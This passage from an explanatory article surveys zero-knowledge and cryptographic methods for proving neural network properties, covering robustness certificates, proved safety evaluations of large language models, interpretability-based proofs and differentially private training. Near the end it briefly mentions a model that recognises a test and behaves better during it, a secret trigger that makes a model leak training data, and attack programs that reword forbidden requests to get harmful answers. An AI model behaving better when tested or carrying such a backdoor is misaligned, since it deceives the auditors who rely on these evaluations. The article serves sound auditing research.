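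A Lyapunov condition would need further checks of this kind, because V and the equations of motion often contain squares and products. Squares would be easy to add, because z² is convex and therefore lies below the line through its endpoints and above each of its tangents. A product of two secret quantities would need a new set of bounds.

### The four-point check

Sigmoid and tanh are smooth, S-shaped activation functions. Sigmoid, which is eᶻ/(1 + eᶻ), rises from 0 to 1. It is convex to the left of zero and concave to the right, so endpoint checks are no longer enough.

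For z between −2 and 2, the proposed upper line 0.2z + 0.52 is above sigmoid at both endpoints but isn't an upper bound. At z = −2 the line is at 0.120 and sigmoid is at 0.119, and at z = 2 they are at 0.920 and 0.881. At z = 0.96, however, the line is at 0.712, below sigmoid at 0.723.

The gap between the line and the curve is smallest either at an endpoint or at a point where the two have the same slope. The slope of sigmoid rises until z = 0 and falls afterwards, so it takes each positive value below its maximum exactly twice. For a slope of 0.2, the two points are z₁ = −0.96 and z₂ = 0.96. Checking the endpoints and these two points is therefore enough for the whole interval. The line passes all four checks when raised to 0.2z + 0.54.

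Secrecy complicates this test. The line may pass below the curve at z₂ if z₂ lies outside the neuron's range, so an ordinary program would skip the check in that case. In a proof, the developer would have to declare which case applies to each neuron, and this would give the auditor information about the neuron's range, which depends on the secret weights.

Zhong and colleagues avoid the declaration with a single inequality. If the range runs from l to u and h is the upper line, the prover shows that

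(u − z₂) × (h(z₂) − sigmoid(z₂)) ≥ 0.

When z₂ is below u, the first factor is positive, so the line must lie on or above the curve at z₂. When z₂ is above u, the first factor is negative, and the inequality holds if the line lies on or below the curve.

Suppose the range runs from −2 to 0.5. CROWN uses the line through the two endpoints of the curve, whose slope is about 0.201. Sigmoid has that slope at z₂ ≈ 0.95, outside the range, where the line is about 0.008 below the curve. The factors are about −0.45 and −0.008, so their product is positive and the check passes. The auditor sees the same check for every neuron and never learns which case applied.

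At the left-hand point z₁, the prover always shows that the line lies on or above the curve. Both conditions are slightly stricter than necessary, because some valid lines would fail them when z₁ or z₂ is outside the range. Zhong and colleagues prove that the lines CROWN selects always pass, so the developer loses no certificates that CROWN would find.

### What the proofs cost

Zhong and colleagues tested PANDA on networks that recognise handwritten digits and on a few smaller applications. One of these applications classifies medical queries as high or low risk, much like the hospital's model. The region in that case is a set of numerical vectors around an encoded query, so a proof covers a misspelt version of the query only if its encoding falls inside the region.

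Each proof ran on one processor core with up to 72 GiB of memory. The table gives average times, and the first number in each network's size is the number of layers, including the output layer.

| Network | Activation | Time to prove | Time to verify | Proof size | CROWN alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical queries, 2 × 128 | ReLU | 23 s | 0.8 s | 3 MB | 0.00013 s |
| Digits, 3 × 1,024 | ReLU | 102 s | 4.6 s | 9 MB | 0.22 s |
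| Digits, 4 × 1,024 | ReLU | 226 s | 9.6 s | 17 MB | 0.44 s |
| Digits, 4 × 1,024 | Sigmoid | 327 s | 14.1 s | 31 MB | 0.47 s |
| Digits, 4 × 1,024 | Tanh | 334 s | 14.3 s | 32 MB | 0.46 s |

The networks in the last three rows have about 2.9 million parameters. Proving robustness for the networks with 1,024 neurons per layer took roughly 100 to 1,000 times as long as running CROWN without secrecy.

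Even verifying the proof took 20 to 50 times as long as running CROWN. For the largest ReLU network, verification took 9.6 seconds, while an auditor with access to the weights could run CROWN in 0.44 seconds. The proof is also larger than the weights it hides, which take up about 5 MB (2.9 million weights at 14 bits each). At this scale, the proof doesn't save the auditor any time, and the reason to use it is that the developer can keep its weights private.

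Lookups account for most of the proving time. In one set of measurements on a 3 × 1,024 ReLU network, they took 66 of 107 seconds, while the proofs of matrix multiplication took less than 9. Speeding up lookups would therefore help more than speeding up the matrix multiplication proofs.

For simplicity, Zhong and colleagues measured these timings using versions of the cryptographic components that are not zero-knowledge. The measured proofs therefore do not protect the weights, and the researchers warn against using the implementation with confidential models. Based on experience with other systems, they estimate that the zero-knowledge versions would increase proving time by only a small constant factor, but they did not measure the increase. They also tested the effect of quantisation, but did not prove a limit on it.

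Each proof covers one public input and one radius. Generating proofs for 10,000 inputs on the largest ReLU network, at 226 seconds each, would take about 26 days on one core, though the developer could divide the work among many cores because the proofs are independent. The auditor would need about 27 hours on one core to verify them, and the proofs would occupy 170 GB. They would cover only the 10,000 small regions around the chosen inputs, not the inputs between those regions. The auditor should choose the inputs, because a developer could otherwise submit proofs only for cases where its model does well.

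### When CROWN finds no certificate

CROWN is an incomplete verifier, which means that it can fail to certify a property that is true. Take a network with the margin

0.6 − ReLU(x) + 2·ReLU(x − 0.5)

for x between −1 and 1. The margin is lowest at x = 0.5, where it equals 0.1, so the classification never changes.

The upper line for ReLU(x) is again (x + 1)/2. The other neuron has a positive coefficient and needs a lower line, a(x − 0.5), with a between 0 and 1. The best choice is a = 1/4, which makes x cancel and gives

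margin ≥ 0.6 − 0.5 − 0.25 = −0.15.

Every other value of a gives a lower number, so no lines of this kind certify the network. The developer therefore cannot prove the claim, even though it is true.

Splitting the region can help. For x between −1 and 0, both neurons are zero and the margin is 0.6. For x between 0 and 1, ReLU(x) equals x, and the lower line with a = 1/2 gives

margin ≥ 0.6 − x + (x − 0.5) = 0.1.

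The developer can therefore cover the original region with two proofs, one for x₀ = −0.5 and one for x₀ = 0.5, each with a radius of 0.5.

Splitting the input range works well for one input variable, but an image of a handwritten digit can have 784 pixels, and halving the range of each would produce 2⁷⁸⁴ pieces. Verifiers for large networks can instead split according to whether a particular neuron is positive or negative. This often requires far fewer pieces, although the number can still grow exponentially in the worst case. A zero-knowledge version would also have to hide which neurons the developer split, because a good choice depends on the weights.

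The size of the gap depends on the model and the region. Zhong and colleagues ran 100 tests on each of their smaller applications. CROWN certified 54 of the medical queries, 18 tests on a lunar lander controller, and 3 tests on a model that distinguishes people from bots. PANDA produced a proof for every case that CROWN certified. In the remaining cases, the model may not be robust, or it may be robust but CROWN could not show it.

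An auditor who receives no proof therefore cannot conclude that the property is false. To disprove the property, someone has to find an input in the region that the model classifies differently. That input is a simple certificate, because one inference proof confirms the model's output on it. An auditor who can query the model can search for such an input without seeing the weights.

### Other kinds of certificate

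*FairProof* (Yadav, Roy Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024), the earlier fairness system, handled about 100 parameters and used a different certificate. A ReLU network is linear wherever the same neurons are active. In the first hand-worked example, the margin is 1.5 − x for positive x, where only h₁ is active, and 1.5 + x for negative x, where only h₂ is active. Checking both pieces gives the exact minimum margin, 0.5.

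As Zhong and colleagues describe it, FairProof enumerates these patterns of active neurons before it makes the proof. A network with 20 hidden neurons can have up to 2²⁰ patterns, or about a million, and each further neuron can double the number. Zhong and colleagues compared the two systems on a model from FairProof's own tests and on small digit networks:

| | FairProof | PANDA |
|---|---|---|
| FairProof's test model: time to prove | 66 s | 35 s |
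| FairProof's test model: time to verify | 0.02 s | 1.2 s |
| FairProof's test model: proof size | 19 KB | 4 MB |
| Digit network with 20 hidden neurons | No proof in five attempts | 23 s |

Of the five attempts on the digit network, four ran for more than an hour in the final phase and one used more than 512 GiB of memory. The comparison is weakened because Yadav and colleagues never released the code for FairProof's first phase, so Zhong and colleagues had to write their own version. It is also weakened because the result for the test model comes from a single run and PANDA's time excludes the overhead of zero knowledge. The twofold difference on a tiny model could easily change, but the failure at 20 hidden neurons follows from the exponential growth in patterns. FairProof's proofs remain much smaller and faster to verify on the models it can handle.

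Azkaban, which Das, Ng and colleagues published in 2026, is closer to PANDA. According to Zhong and colleagues, Azkaban makes zero-knowledge proofs about DeepZono, an algorithm that works forward through the network instead of backward.

DeepZono describes each quantity as a sum of shared unknowns that lie between −1 and 1. In the first example, x is one of these unknowns. For x between −1 and 1, ReLU(x) lies between x/2 and x/2 + 1/2, so it equals x/2 + 1/4 + e₂/4 for some e₂ between −1 and 1. Similarly, ReLU(−x) equals −x/2 + 1/4 + e₃/4. Adding the two cancels x and leaves 1/2 + (e₂ + e₃)/4, which is at most 1, so the margin is again at least 0.5. As with CROWN's lines, the method succeeds because the expressions for both neurons contain the same x.

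Azkaban also accounts for rounding errors by calculation, while PANDA relies on tests. Zhong and colleagues report that PANDA is faster and produces substantially smaller proofs, but they give no side-by-side figures and are comparing a rival's system with their own.

### Proofs of logical statements

A more general approach writes the property as a logical statement and uses a proof of that statement as the certificate. The developer assumes that some input in the region violates the property and derives a contradiction. In the first example, a violation would require h₁ + h₂ ≥ 1.5. But h₁ ≤ (x + 1)/2 and h₂ ≤ (1 − x)/2, so h₁ + h₂ ≤ 1, a contradiction. Some exact verifiers for neural networks already produce such proofs, with a separate contradiction for each case they consider.

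Several systems can check a logical proof without revealing it. ZKUNSAT, from 2022, works with statements made of true-or-false variables. It checks a chain of simple deductions that ends in a contradiction. One such deduction is concluding "B or C" from "A or B" and "not A or C". ZKSMT extends the idea to statements that include arithmetic, and zkPi checks proofs written for Lean, a program in which mathematicians state and verify theorems.

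These systems could handle properties for which nobody has designed a special certificate. But for a secret network, the inequalities contain the weights, so the developer would have to prove both that the inequalities correctly describe the committed network and that the deductions are valid. The derivation can also be very long, because an exact verifier may have to consider a huge number of cases.

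CROWN's transcript is also a logical proof, but it follows a fixed pattern. Each step is either a matrix product or one of a few standard checks on a line, so PANDA can prove thousands of similar steps together. This makes it faster than a general proof checker, which has to allow for any valid rule at any step, but PANDA can't prove properties that linear bounds cannot establish.

### When the input is secret as well

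PANDA requires the auditor to know x₀. For the hospital's model, x₀ is a patient's record, which the patient may not want to share with the hospital or anyone else. *Privacy-Preserving Robustness Verification for Neural Networks* (Song, Luan and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for this case, SecureCROWN. A model owner and a data owner run CROWN together, and neither sees the other's secret.

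SecureCROWN uses two-party computation instead of a zero-knowledge proof. Each party splits its numbers into two random-looking shares and sends one share to the other party. For example, the model owner could split the weight 7 into 62 and 45, which add up to 107, or 7 modulo 100. Neither share alone reveals anything about the weight.

The parties can add secret numbers by adding their own shares. To multiply x by y, they need help from a dealer whom both trust. The dealer gives them shares of two random numbers a and b and of their product c. The parties reveal x − a and y − b, which look random, and compute shares of

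xy = c + (y − b)a + (x − a)b + (x − a)(y − b).

Like PANDA, SecureCROWN has to hide which case each neuron falls into. The slope of the upper line for ReLU is 1 if the neuron is always active, 0 if it never is, and u/(u − l) otherwise. A program that branched on these cases would reveal which one applied, so Song and colleagues replace the branches with the same arithmetic for every case. One such formula is ReLU(u)/(ReLU(u) + ReLU(−l)), which gives the correct slope in all three cases unless l and u are both zero.

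At the end, the model owner sends its share of the margin's lower bound to the data owner, who adds the two shares. The result is "robust" if the bound is above zero and "unknown" otherwise, since SecureCROWN is as incomplete as CROWN. Runs took between 0.1 and 200 seconds, depending on the model and connection speed. SecureCROWN supports fully connected networks with ReLU activations.

Song and colleagues prove that the system is secure if both parties are honest but curious, meaning that they follow the protocol but try to learn what they can from the messages they receive. This assumption suits a patient who trusts the hospital to follow the rules but does not want to give it the record, but not an audit, where the developer gains from a favourable result. A dishonest hospital could enter the weights of a more robust model, because the protocol does not check that they belong to the model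 the hospital actually uses. Also, only the data owner, who took part in the computation, has reason to trust the result, whereas anyone can check a PANDA proof.

### Testing random points

A much simpler approach is to test randomly chosen inputs from the region. Han (2025), in *Probabilistic Zero-Knowledge Proofs for Neural Network Robustness*, combines verifiable randomness with proofs that the network produced the stated outputs. Each test is an ordinary inference proof, so the developer doesn't need to compute bounds on neurons or search for a certificate.

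The randomness has to be verifiable because a developer that could choose the points would choose ones that its model classifies correctly. The developer must also be unable to redraw the points. If the model is wrong on 0.3% of the region, the chance that 1,000 random points all miss the errors is 0.997¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%. A developer that could secretly redraw the points would need about 20 attempts on average to pass.

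If a test draws 1,000 points from the region fairly and only once, and the model answers correctly on all of them, the auditor can be 95% confident that the model is wrong on less than about 0.3% of the region. This may be enough for random sensor errors. But it does not establish local robustness, because the model could still be wrong at points the test did not sample.

The difference between testing a sample of inputs and proving a property for every input matters most when someone is looking for a weakness. Suppose a model misclassifies an image whenever 20 particular pixels are all brighter than in x₀. If each pixel is independently equally likely to become brighter or darker, this happens for one in 2²⁰ images in the region, or about one in a million. A test with 1,000 random images would miss the problem 99.9% of the time, but an attacker who knew about it could cause it by brightening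 those 20 pixels.

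## What can be proved about a large language model's behaviour?

The certificates in the previous section cover regions of numerical inputs to networks with a few million parameters. Large language models have billions of parameters, and their inputs are sequences of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Replacing one token is a discrete change, not a small numerical one, and adding "not" can reverse a request's meaning. Requests with similar meanings therefore don't form a simple region that a certificate could cover.

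What a developer can prove about such a model is mostly a test result. The committed weights gave certain answers to certain prompts, and enough of the answers passed:

*I know weights W that open commitment C, such that f(W, xᵢ) = yᵢ for each prompt xᵢ, and at least a share s of the answers yᵢ pass the grading rule.*

This is a property proof whose domain is a list. It consists of many inference proofs and a count.

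### How a proved test works

South, Camuto and colleagues (2024), in *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*, set out a general scheme for such tests. They used ezkl, an open-source toolkit that converts a model into a circuit. The scheme has five parts:

1. The developer commits to the weights by publishing a hash of them.
2. The developer or an auditor chooses the test inputs.
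3. The developer runs the model on each input and makes an inference proof for each output. It can compute all the outputs first and prove them later, on many machines at once.
4. A grading rule turns each output into a pass or a fail.
5. The developer packages the proofs and the score so that anyone can check that every proof refers to the same commitment.

The simplest package bundles all the inference proofs with their outputs, so anyone can compute the score. Outsiders can also use it to answer new questions later. For instance, if a developer reported only the overall accuracy of a face recognition model, an outsider could check whether accuracy was lower for some groups. But a competitor could also train a copy of the model on the published outputs.

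To keep the outputs secret, the developer can make one more proof, which shows that all the inference proofs are valid and that their outputs give the stated score. The auditor then learns only the score. This takes more computation, and someone has to check the code that calculates the score, since an error there would produce a valid proof of the wrong score.

The auditor must know the commitment, the architecture, the grading rule, the number of prompts and how they were chosen. The prompts themselves can stay hidden behind a hash, but a score of 99% on an unknown test means very little. South and colleagues think hidden tests are useful if a regulator runs them, because developers can't train on prompts that never appear online. But the developer has to read the prompts to run them, so each set stays secret only until its first use.

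The scheme worked on small models in 2024. A proof for an image classifier with 19,800 parameters took 3.1 seconds. For the largest language model tested, a version of nanoGPT with 250,000 parameters, a proof covering one token took 2,781 seconds, and the prover needed a 219 GB key file. At this rate, proving a 100-token answer would take more than three days on one machine.

### Grading the answers

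Grading a multiple-choice question means comparing one token with an answer key, which adds almost nothing to the proof. HumanEval, a benchmark in which a model writes short programs, is harder because grading requires running each program to see whether it works. An auditor who has the programs can run them without cryptography. If the developer keeps them secret, it has to prove that it ran them correctly.

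Most safety questions have no answer key, so the grader is often a second language model, which serves as the harmfulness classifier G described earlier. Call its weights V. If the answers and V are public, the auditor can run G itself. If the answers are secret, the developer has to prove a second inference for each prompt,

gᵢ = G(V, xᵢ, yᵢ),

and show that the same secret yᵢ appears in both proofs. With a grader as large as the tested model, this at least doubles the work, because the grader reads the prompt as well as the answer. The statement also has to fix V, the grader's instructions and the rule by which it picks its tokens. A developer that could choose any of these could choose a lenient grader.

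A regulator might want to keep V secret from developers so that they can't train against it. If the developer also keeps its answers secret from the regulator, neither holds the whole witness, so they would need a joint computation like the one in SecureCROWN to make the proof.

Harmful answers that the grader misses weaken the result. If the grader detects 80% of a model's harmful answers, a proved bound of 0.1% on flagged answers gives a bound of 0.1/0.8 = 0.125% on harmful ones. If it detects only 20%, the bound is 0.5%. The proof does not establish the detection rate, so people have to estimate it by reading a sample of answers. The sample has to come from the same model, because a grader may recognise one model's harmful answers and miss another's.

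### Proving a whole answer in one pass

A language model writes one token at a time and reads all the text so far before each new one. South and colleagues made a separate proof for each token, which repeats much of the work. Most current language models are transformers, a type of network that computes the scores for the next token at every position when it reads a finished text. Newer systems use this to avoid the repeated work.

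In *Sable*, a proof system for language models (Solberg, 2026), the developer first generates the answer normally. The developer then runs the model once over the prompt and answer together, and proves that each answer token is the one selected by the scores at the previous position. For a prompt of P tokens and an answer of G tokens, this pass covers P + G − 1 positions, because the model never processes the last token of the answer.

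The proof also has to cover where the answer ends. Otherwise, a developer could cut off a harmful answer after a harmless first sentence, and the proof would still be valid because the remaining tokens were chosen correctly. Sable's statement therefore requires the answer to end with a stop token or at an agreed maximum length.

Many models choose their tokens partly at random, so a developer could keep generating answers until it got a harmless one. Sable derives the random numbers from a hash of several values, including one the client picks, so each prompt has exactly one correct answer.

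### What the current systems have achieved

zkLLM, which Haochen Sun, Jason Li and Hongyang Zhang published in 2024, was the first to reach models of 13 billion parameters, and Peng and colleagues call it a milestone for that reason. It uses lookup tables for activation functions and a special protocol for attention, the step in which a transformer combines information from different tokens. Its proofs are short. Wang (2026), in *NanoZK*, lists 126 KB for GPT-2, a language model from 2019 with about 124 million parameters.

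FlashProve, which Anthropic released in 2026, proves answers from Llama 4 Maverick. This model has about 401 billion parameters but uses only about 16 billion for each token, an arrangement called a mixture of experts. The table gives Solberg's figures for zkLLM, FlashProve and his own system, each on one graphics processor (GPU).

| System | Model | Text covered in one run | GPU | Time to prove | Proof size | Hides the weights |
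|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | Llama 2, 13 billion | 2,048 tokens | A100 | 803 s | 126 KB for GPT-2 | Yes |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick | 24 prompts of 1,024 tokens | H100 | 223 s | 18.8 MB per prompt | Yes |
| Sable | Qwen2.5, 32 billion | 4,096 tokens | RTX PRO 6000 | 92.5 s | 135 MiB | No |
| Sable | Qwen2.5, 32 billion | 4 texts of 4,096 tokens | RTX PRO 6000 | 253 s | 239 MiB | No |
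| Sable | Qwen2.5, 32 billion | 16,384 tokens | RTX PRO 6000 | 398 s | 346 MiB | No |

The times can't be used to rank the systems, because the systems prove different statements. By default, a FlashProve proof covers one token, the one with the highest score after the prompt. An optional setting checks every token of a stored answer, but against a looser rule than "highest score". FlashProve does not check random sampling, and it accepts a truncated answer as a valid shorter one. Sable checks all of this but is not zero-knowledge. It also uses a simpler commitment, which anyone can recompute from published weights.

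Sable's times work out to 0.69 picoseconds per parameter and token for one text of 4,096 tokens, 0.48 for four such texts in one proof, and 0.75 for one text of 16,384 tokens. Proving four texts together takes less time per token because they share the work on the weights. The longer text takes more time per token because attention compares every token with all earlier ones, so that part of the work grows with the square of the length.

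Sable gets much of its speed from a small field, with p of about 2.1 billion instead of 2²⁵⁴. In a small field, a large sum can exceed p and wrap round to a wrong value that still satisfies the equations, so Solberg proves a limit on every intermediate value. The lookup check described earlier, which adds up terms of the form 1/(β + a), can also fail. If a false value a appears p times, its terms add up to p/(β + a), which is zero in the field, so the check does not detect it. One proof for 4,096 tokens requires about 108 billion lookups, more than p, so Sable splits them into 103 groups that are each smaller than p.

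Each Sable proof reveals a small part of an encoded form of the weights. Solberg calculates that an outsider could recover all the weights from about 19,000 proofs, and therefore recommends the system only for models whose weights are public. An auditor with a suitable GPU can run such a model themselves, taking 1.9 seconds on a text that takes 92.5 seconds to prove. The proof helps an auditor without a suitable GPU, who can check it in 19 seconds on one processor core.

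*DeepProve*, by Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues (2026), also covers all the tokens of an answer. It proves about 174 tokens per minute for GPT-2 and 86 for Google's Gemma 3, and verification takes between 1 and 3.7 seconds. Dividing the work among several machines raises the rate to 1,855 tokens per minute. Gailly and colleagues present it as a zero-knowledge system and say that zkLLM handles only certain components of inference, such as the function that turns scores into probabilities. If so, zkLLM's 803 seconds is not the time needed to prove a complete answer.

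NanoZK makes a separate zero-knowledge proof for each layer. Each proof refers to public commitments to the layer's input and output, and the auditor checks that the output commitment of one layer is the input commitment of the next. Different machines can therefore prove different layers, and the proofs for 12 layers total about 83 KB. Wang measured complete layers only up to a width of 128, where one layer took 94 seconds on a CPU. He projects that proving GPT-2, which has 12 layers of width 768, would take 14 minutes with a GPU.

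Wang also suggests that an auditor with little time could check only the layers that affect the output most. This makes the result much weaker, because a developer that changes only the unchecked layers escapes detection. To prevent this, the auditor has to pick the layers at random after the developer has committed to all the intermediate values.

Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026) say existing proof systems take hundreds of seconds per query for models with billions of parameters, and propose a faster check that uses sampling. FlashProve and Sable already take less time than that for some tasks, but proving still takes far longer than running the model. For Sable on Qwen2.5, it takes between 41 and 50 times as long.

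### Which model the test result describes

Ordinary language models use floating-point arithmetic, in which the order of additions can change the result slightly. The order depends on the hardware and on how many requests a server handles at once, so the same weights and prompt can give different scores each time. If the difference changes one token, every later token may change too. A proof needs an exact function, so Solberg defines an integer version of each model, in which the rules fix every rounding step.

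The integer and original versions of Qwen2.5 score similarly on common benchmarks. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects, the integer version scores 81.8% and the original 83.2%. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, they score 88.0% and 88.6%. But given the same encyclopaedia text, they rank different next tokens as most likely at 13.7% of positions. FlashProve's integer model differs from its original in this way at 6.8% of positions on one set of texts and 9.4% on another.

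A developer that proves a safety score for the integer version and then serves the original is serving an untested model. Their similar benchmark scores don't show that the original is equally safe, because a harmful answer may depend on a few tokens near the start, where the model either refuses or begins to comply. For the proof to apply, the developer has to serve the integer version. Sable's author built a server for this purpose. It generates text about as fast as a common 8-bit version when handling one request at a time, and at 79% of that speed when handling 32.

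Song's *FlashProve-Next* (2026), a separate project from Anthropic's FlashProve, is an attempt to prove answers from ordinary floating-point servers without changing the servers. The proof for a model with 0.6 billion parameters took 450 seconds on a GPU, and part of the argument that the proof is zero-knowledge is still missing.

### What a test without failures proves

Testing 1,000 random points without an error gave a limit of about 0.3% on the error rate, and the same reasoning works for n random prompts. If the model fails on none of them, the 95% limit on its failure rate p is where

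(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. With 3,000 prompts and no failures, the failure rate is therefore below about 0.1%. One failure raises the limit to about 4.7/n, or 0.16%, and two failures raise it to 6.3/n, or 0.21%.

At zkLLM's 803 seconds per text, 3,000 proofs for a model with 13 billion parameters would take about 28 days on one GPU. With Sable and a model of 32 billion parameters, the total depends on the length of the texts:

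| Length of each text | Proofs | Total time on one GPU | Cost at Solberg's rental price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,096 tokens, one text per proof | 3,000 | 3.2 days | About $190 |
| 4,096 tokens, four texts per proof | 750 | 2.2 days | About $130 |
| 16,384 tokens, one text per proof | 3,000 | 13.8 days | About $840 |

The 3,000 separate proofs for texts of 4,096 tokens would take up about 420 GB, and one processor core could check them in about 16 hours. The proofs would also disclose about a tenth of the encoded weights. For tests with one-token answers, such as multiple-choice questions, FlashProve could hide the weights and handle 3,000 prompts of 1,024 tokens in 125 batches, in less than eight hours.

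A developer of large models can afford a few hundred dollars, so cost no longer rules out proving a 0.1% limit on failures. But stricter limits require many more prompts. To show that a model fails less than once in a million prompts, the auditor would need three million prompts without a failure. At 92.5 seconds each, the proofs would take almost nine years on one GPU and cost about $190,000.

The calculation also depends on how the auditor runs the test. The developer must commit to the model before learning the prompts, since it could otherwise train the model on them. The auditor also has to limit the number of attempts, just as it has to stop a developer from redrawing random points. A developer can make another attempt without changing the model, because with a hiding commitment, a new random number ρ gives a new commitment to the same weights that looks like a commitment to a different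 model.

The auditor should also count a missing proof as a failure. Sable's integer model, for example, is undefined for any input that pushes an intermediate value out of range. Solberg found no such input in about 3.5 million tokens of ordinary text or in 160 texts designed to cause trouble. But a developer who gave no proof for an awkward prompt could still blame an out-of-range value, and the auditor could not check this claim if the weights were secret.

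### What the limit does not cover

The limit applies to the distribution the auditor drew the prompts from. If only 30 of the 3,000 prompts were in Swahili, a test without failures shows only that the failure rate in Swahili is below about 10%. Different wordings of the same question provide less evidence than the same number of independent prompts, because the model is likely to pass all of them or fail all of them.

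Even for typical prompts, a 0.1% failure rate can mean many failures. A service with ten million conversations a day could have 10,000 failures a day and still meet the limit.

As with the 20 brightened pixels, an attacker can find a weakness that a random sample misses. If one in 10,000 rewordings of a forbidden request gets past the model's training, a test with 3,000 random rewordings would miss the weakness 74% of the time. A user with a program that tries 10,000 rewordings would have a 63% chance of finding at least one that works, and could then share it.

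An auditor can test for this by drawing prompts from an attack program that rewrites requests to get harmful answers. The limit then applies only to attacks by that program, and a better program may get harmful answers where this one failed. The strongest attack programs use the model's answers to adjust their next prompt. If the answers are secret, the developer also has to prove that the program made each adjustment, because otherwise the developer could substitute weaker attacks.

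Public benchmarks are the weakest basis for a proof, because developers know the prompts in advance. South and colleagues point out that a developer could train a model to do well on a benchmark and then serve that model. Every proof would be valid, including proofs that customers are using the tested weights. Drawing the prompts at random from a public list doesn't help, since the developer can train on the whole list.

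A model that recognises a test and behaves better during it, as Volkswagen's software did, would also pass.

### Proofs about every input to a small transformer

For very small transformers, researchers can prove a minimum accuracy over all possible inputs instead of estimating accuracy from a sample. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) did this for each of the transformers they trained to read K numbers and output the largest.

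The simplest such proof runs the model on every possible input, which gives its exact accuracy. With 64 possible numbers and K = 4, there are 64⁴ inputs, or about 16.8 million, but with K = 8 there are about 280 trillion. A shorter proof has to use some understanding of how the weights do the task, which is what mechanistic interpretability studies.

In a simplified case, the model gives each number it reads an attention weight proportional to eˢ, where s is the number's score, and the weights add up to 1. Suppose s rises by at least 3 from each number to the next larger one. Since e³ is about 20, the largest of four numbers gets a weight of at least 20/(20 + 3) ≈ 0.87, whatever the other three are. Each number then adds its weight to its own output score. It also shifts every output score, including its own, by an amount that follows no pattern and is at most 0.2 times its weight.

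The largest number's output score is therefore at least 0.87 − 0.2 = 0.67, and every other number's score is at most 0.13 + 0.2 = 0.33, so the model is right on every input. The verifier only has to check the 63 steps in s and the 64 × 64 disturbances, about 4,000 values, instead of running the model 16.8 million times.

If the disturbances could reach 0.4 times the weight, the two limits would be 0.47 and 0.53, and the proof would fail. The model might still be right on almost every input, because the disturbances rarely all point in the worst direction. A longer proof could show this by treating more cases separately. Shorter proofs generally give looser limits on accuracy.

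Gross and colleagues measured the trade-off between a proof's length and the tightness of the limit it gives, using 102 ways of constructing a proof on models trained from 151 random starting points. Shorter proofs seemed to require more understanding of the model. At a given length, proofs based on a more faithful account of how the model worked gave tighter limits.

The patternless disturbances are the main obstacle to proofs about larger models. Write each weight matrix as S + E, where S is the part that somebody understands and E is the rest. The product of two such matrices is

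(S₁ + E₁)(S₂ + E₂) = S₁S₂ + S₁E₂ + E₁S₂ + E₁E₂,

and three of the four terms contain a part that nobody understands. With ten matrices, it is 1,023 of 1,024 terms. A short proof has to assume the worst for each of them, and the total soon exceeds the margin between the right answer and the wrong ones.

Activation functions are a further difficulty because a formula like the one above doesn't apply to them. In *Modular addition without black-boxes*, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) made progress on one case, a small transformer that adds numbers and keeps the remainder. They found that its neurons approximate an integral, with each neuron contributing the area of one rectangle under a curve. In *Unifying and Verifying Mechanistic Interpretations*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) studied small networks that learn the multiplication table of a finite group. They used their explanation of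 these networks to prove an accuracy of at least 95% for 45% of the ones they trained.

All these tasks have a formula for the right answer, such as "output the largest number". Ordinary conversation has none, so even with an explanation of every weight in a large language model, the developer would still have no statement to prove. The verifier in this work reads the weights of the small models, but a developer could hide them with the methods used for robustness certificates. Proof length would then matter a great deal, because in the simplified case the developer would have to prove about 4,000 comparisons in zero knowledge, whereas a proof that runs the model on every input would need 16.8 million inference proofs.

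## Why is proving a property different from proving how the model was trained?

Suppose a developer trains the temperature controller u = −kx to imitate a human operator. The operator's log has one entry: at a deviation of 10, the operator applied −1. Training starts from k = 0 and tries to reduce the squared error (u + kx)². One step with a learning rate of 0.005 gives

k = 0 − 0.005 × 2 × 10 × (−1 + 0 × 10) = 0.1.

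The error is now zero, so training stops. The developer can prove every part of this run, including the log, the starting value, the learning rate and the result. But with k = 0.1 the deviation grows by 10% per step, so the controller is unsafe even though the training proof is valid.

Suppose another developer sets k = 1 by hand and claims that it came from ten years of operators' logs, which don't exist. The range proof for k is still valid and the system is still stable, even though the training record is false.

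In *Holding Secrets Accountable* (2024), a public learning algorithm T turns a dataset D and random numbers J into a model M = T(D, J), and the verifier checks the training proof against a commitment to D, J and M. The relation being proved includes no condition on how M behaves. *Certification of Machine Learning Models via Directional Sharpness* (2026) instead presents a method intended to certify how well a finished model generalises to new data, without trusting the prover to follow any prescribed training steps.

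A training proof implies a property only if there is a theorem that every run of the procedure T has that property.

### Differential privacy links a procedure to a property

Differentially private training is the main example of such a theorem. A random training procedure M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if

P(M(D) ∈ E) ≤ e^ε · P(M(D′) ∈ E) + δ

for every set E of possible models and every two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record. Take ε = 0.1 and δ = 0. If 20% of runs with a certain patient's record produce a model in E, then between 18.1% and 22.1% of runs without it do so too. Someone who sees the finished model therefore learns very little about whether the record was in the data.

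The usual method, DP-SGD, changes each training step in two ways. It computes a separate gradient for each record, which is the adjustment to the model based on that record alone, and shortens any gradient longer than a fixed limit, say 1. It then sums the gradients and adds random noise. Removing one record changes the sum by at most 1, which is hard to detect if the noise is several times larger. Further theorems bound the total privacy loss over all the steps. If the developer proves that it shortened the gradients and added the noise correctly, the privacy guarantee follows.

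A proof about a model's weights can't show that it was trained with differential privacy, because differential privacy concerns how likely the training procedure is to produce each model. The same weights could come from training with or without it. *Efficient Public Verification of Private ML via Regularization* (Bell, Thudi and colleagues, 2025) proves that querying the model doesn't help either. A developer can build in a secret trigger that makes the model reveal its training data to anyone with the right key. An auditor without the key would have to forge a digital signature to distinguish this model from one without the trigger.

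Confidential-DPproof, which Ali Shahin Shamsabadi and colleagues published in 2024, proves in zero knowledge that a developer followed DP-SGD. According to Liang and colleagues, proving this took about 100 hours for a simple model with 41,000 parameters. The auditor had to stay online the whole time and received no proof file to pass on to others.

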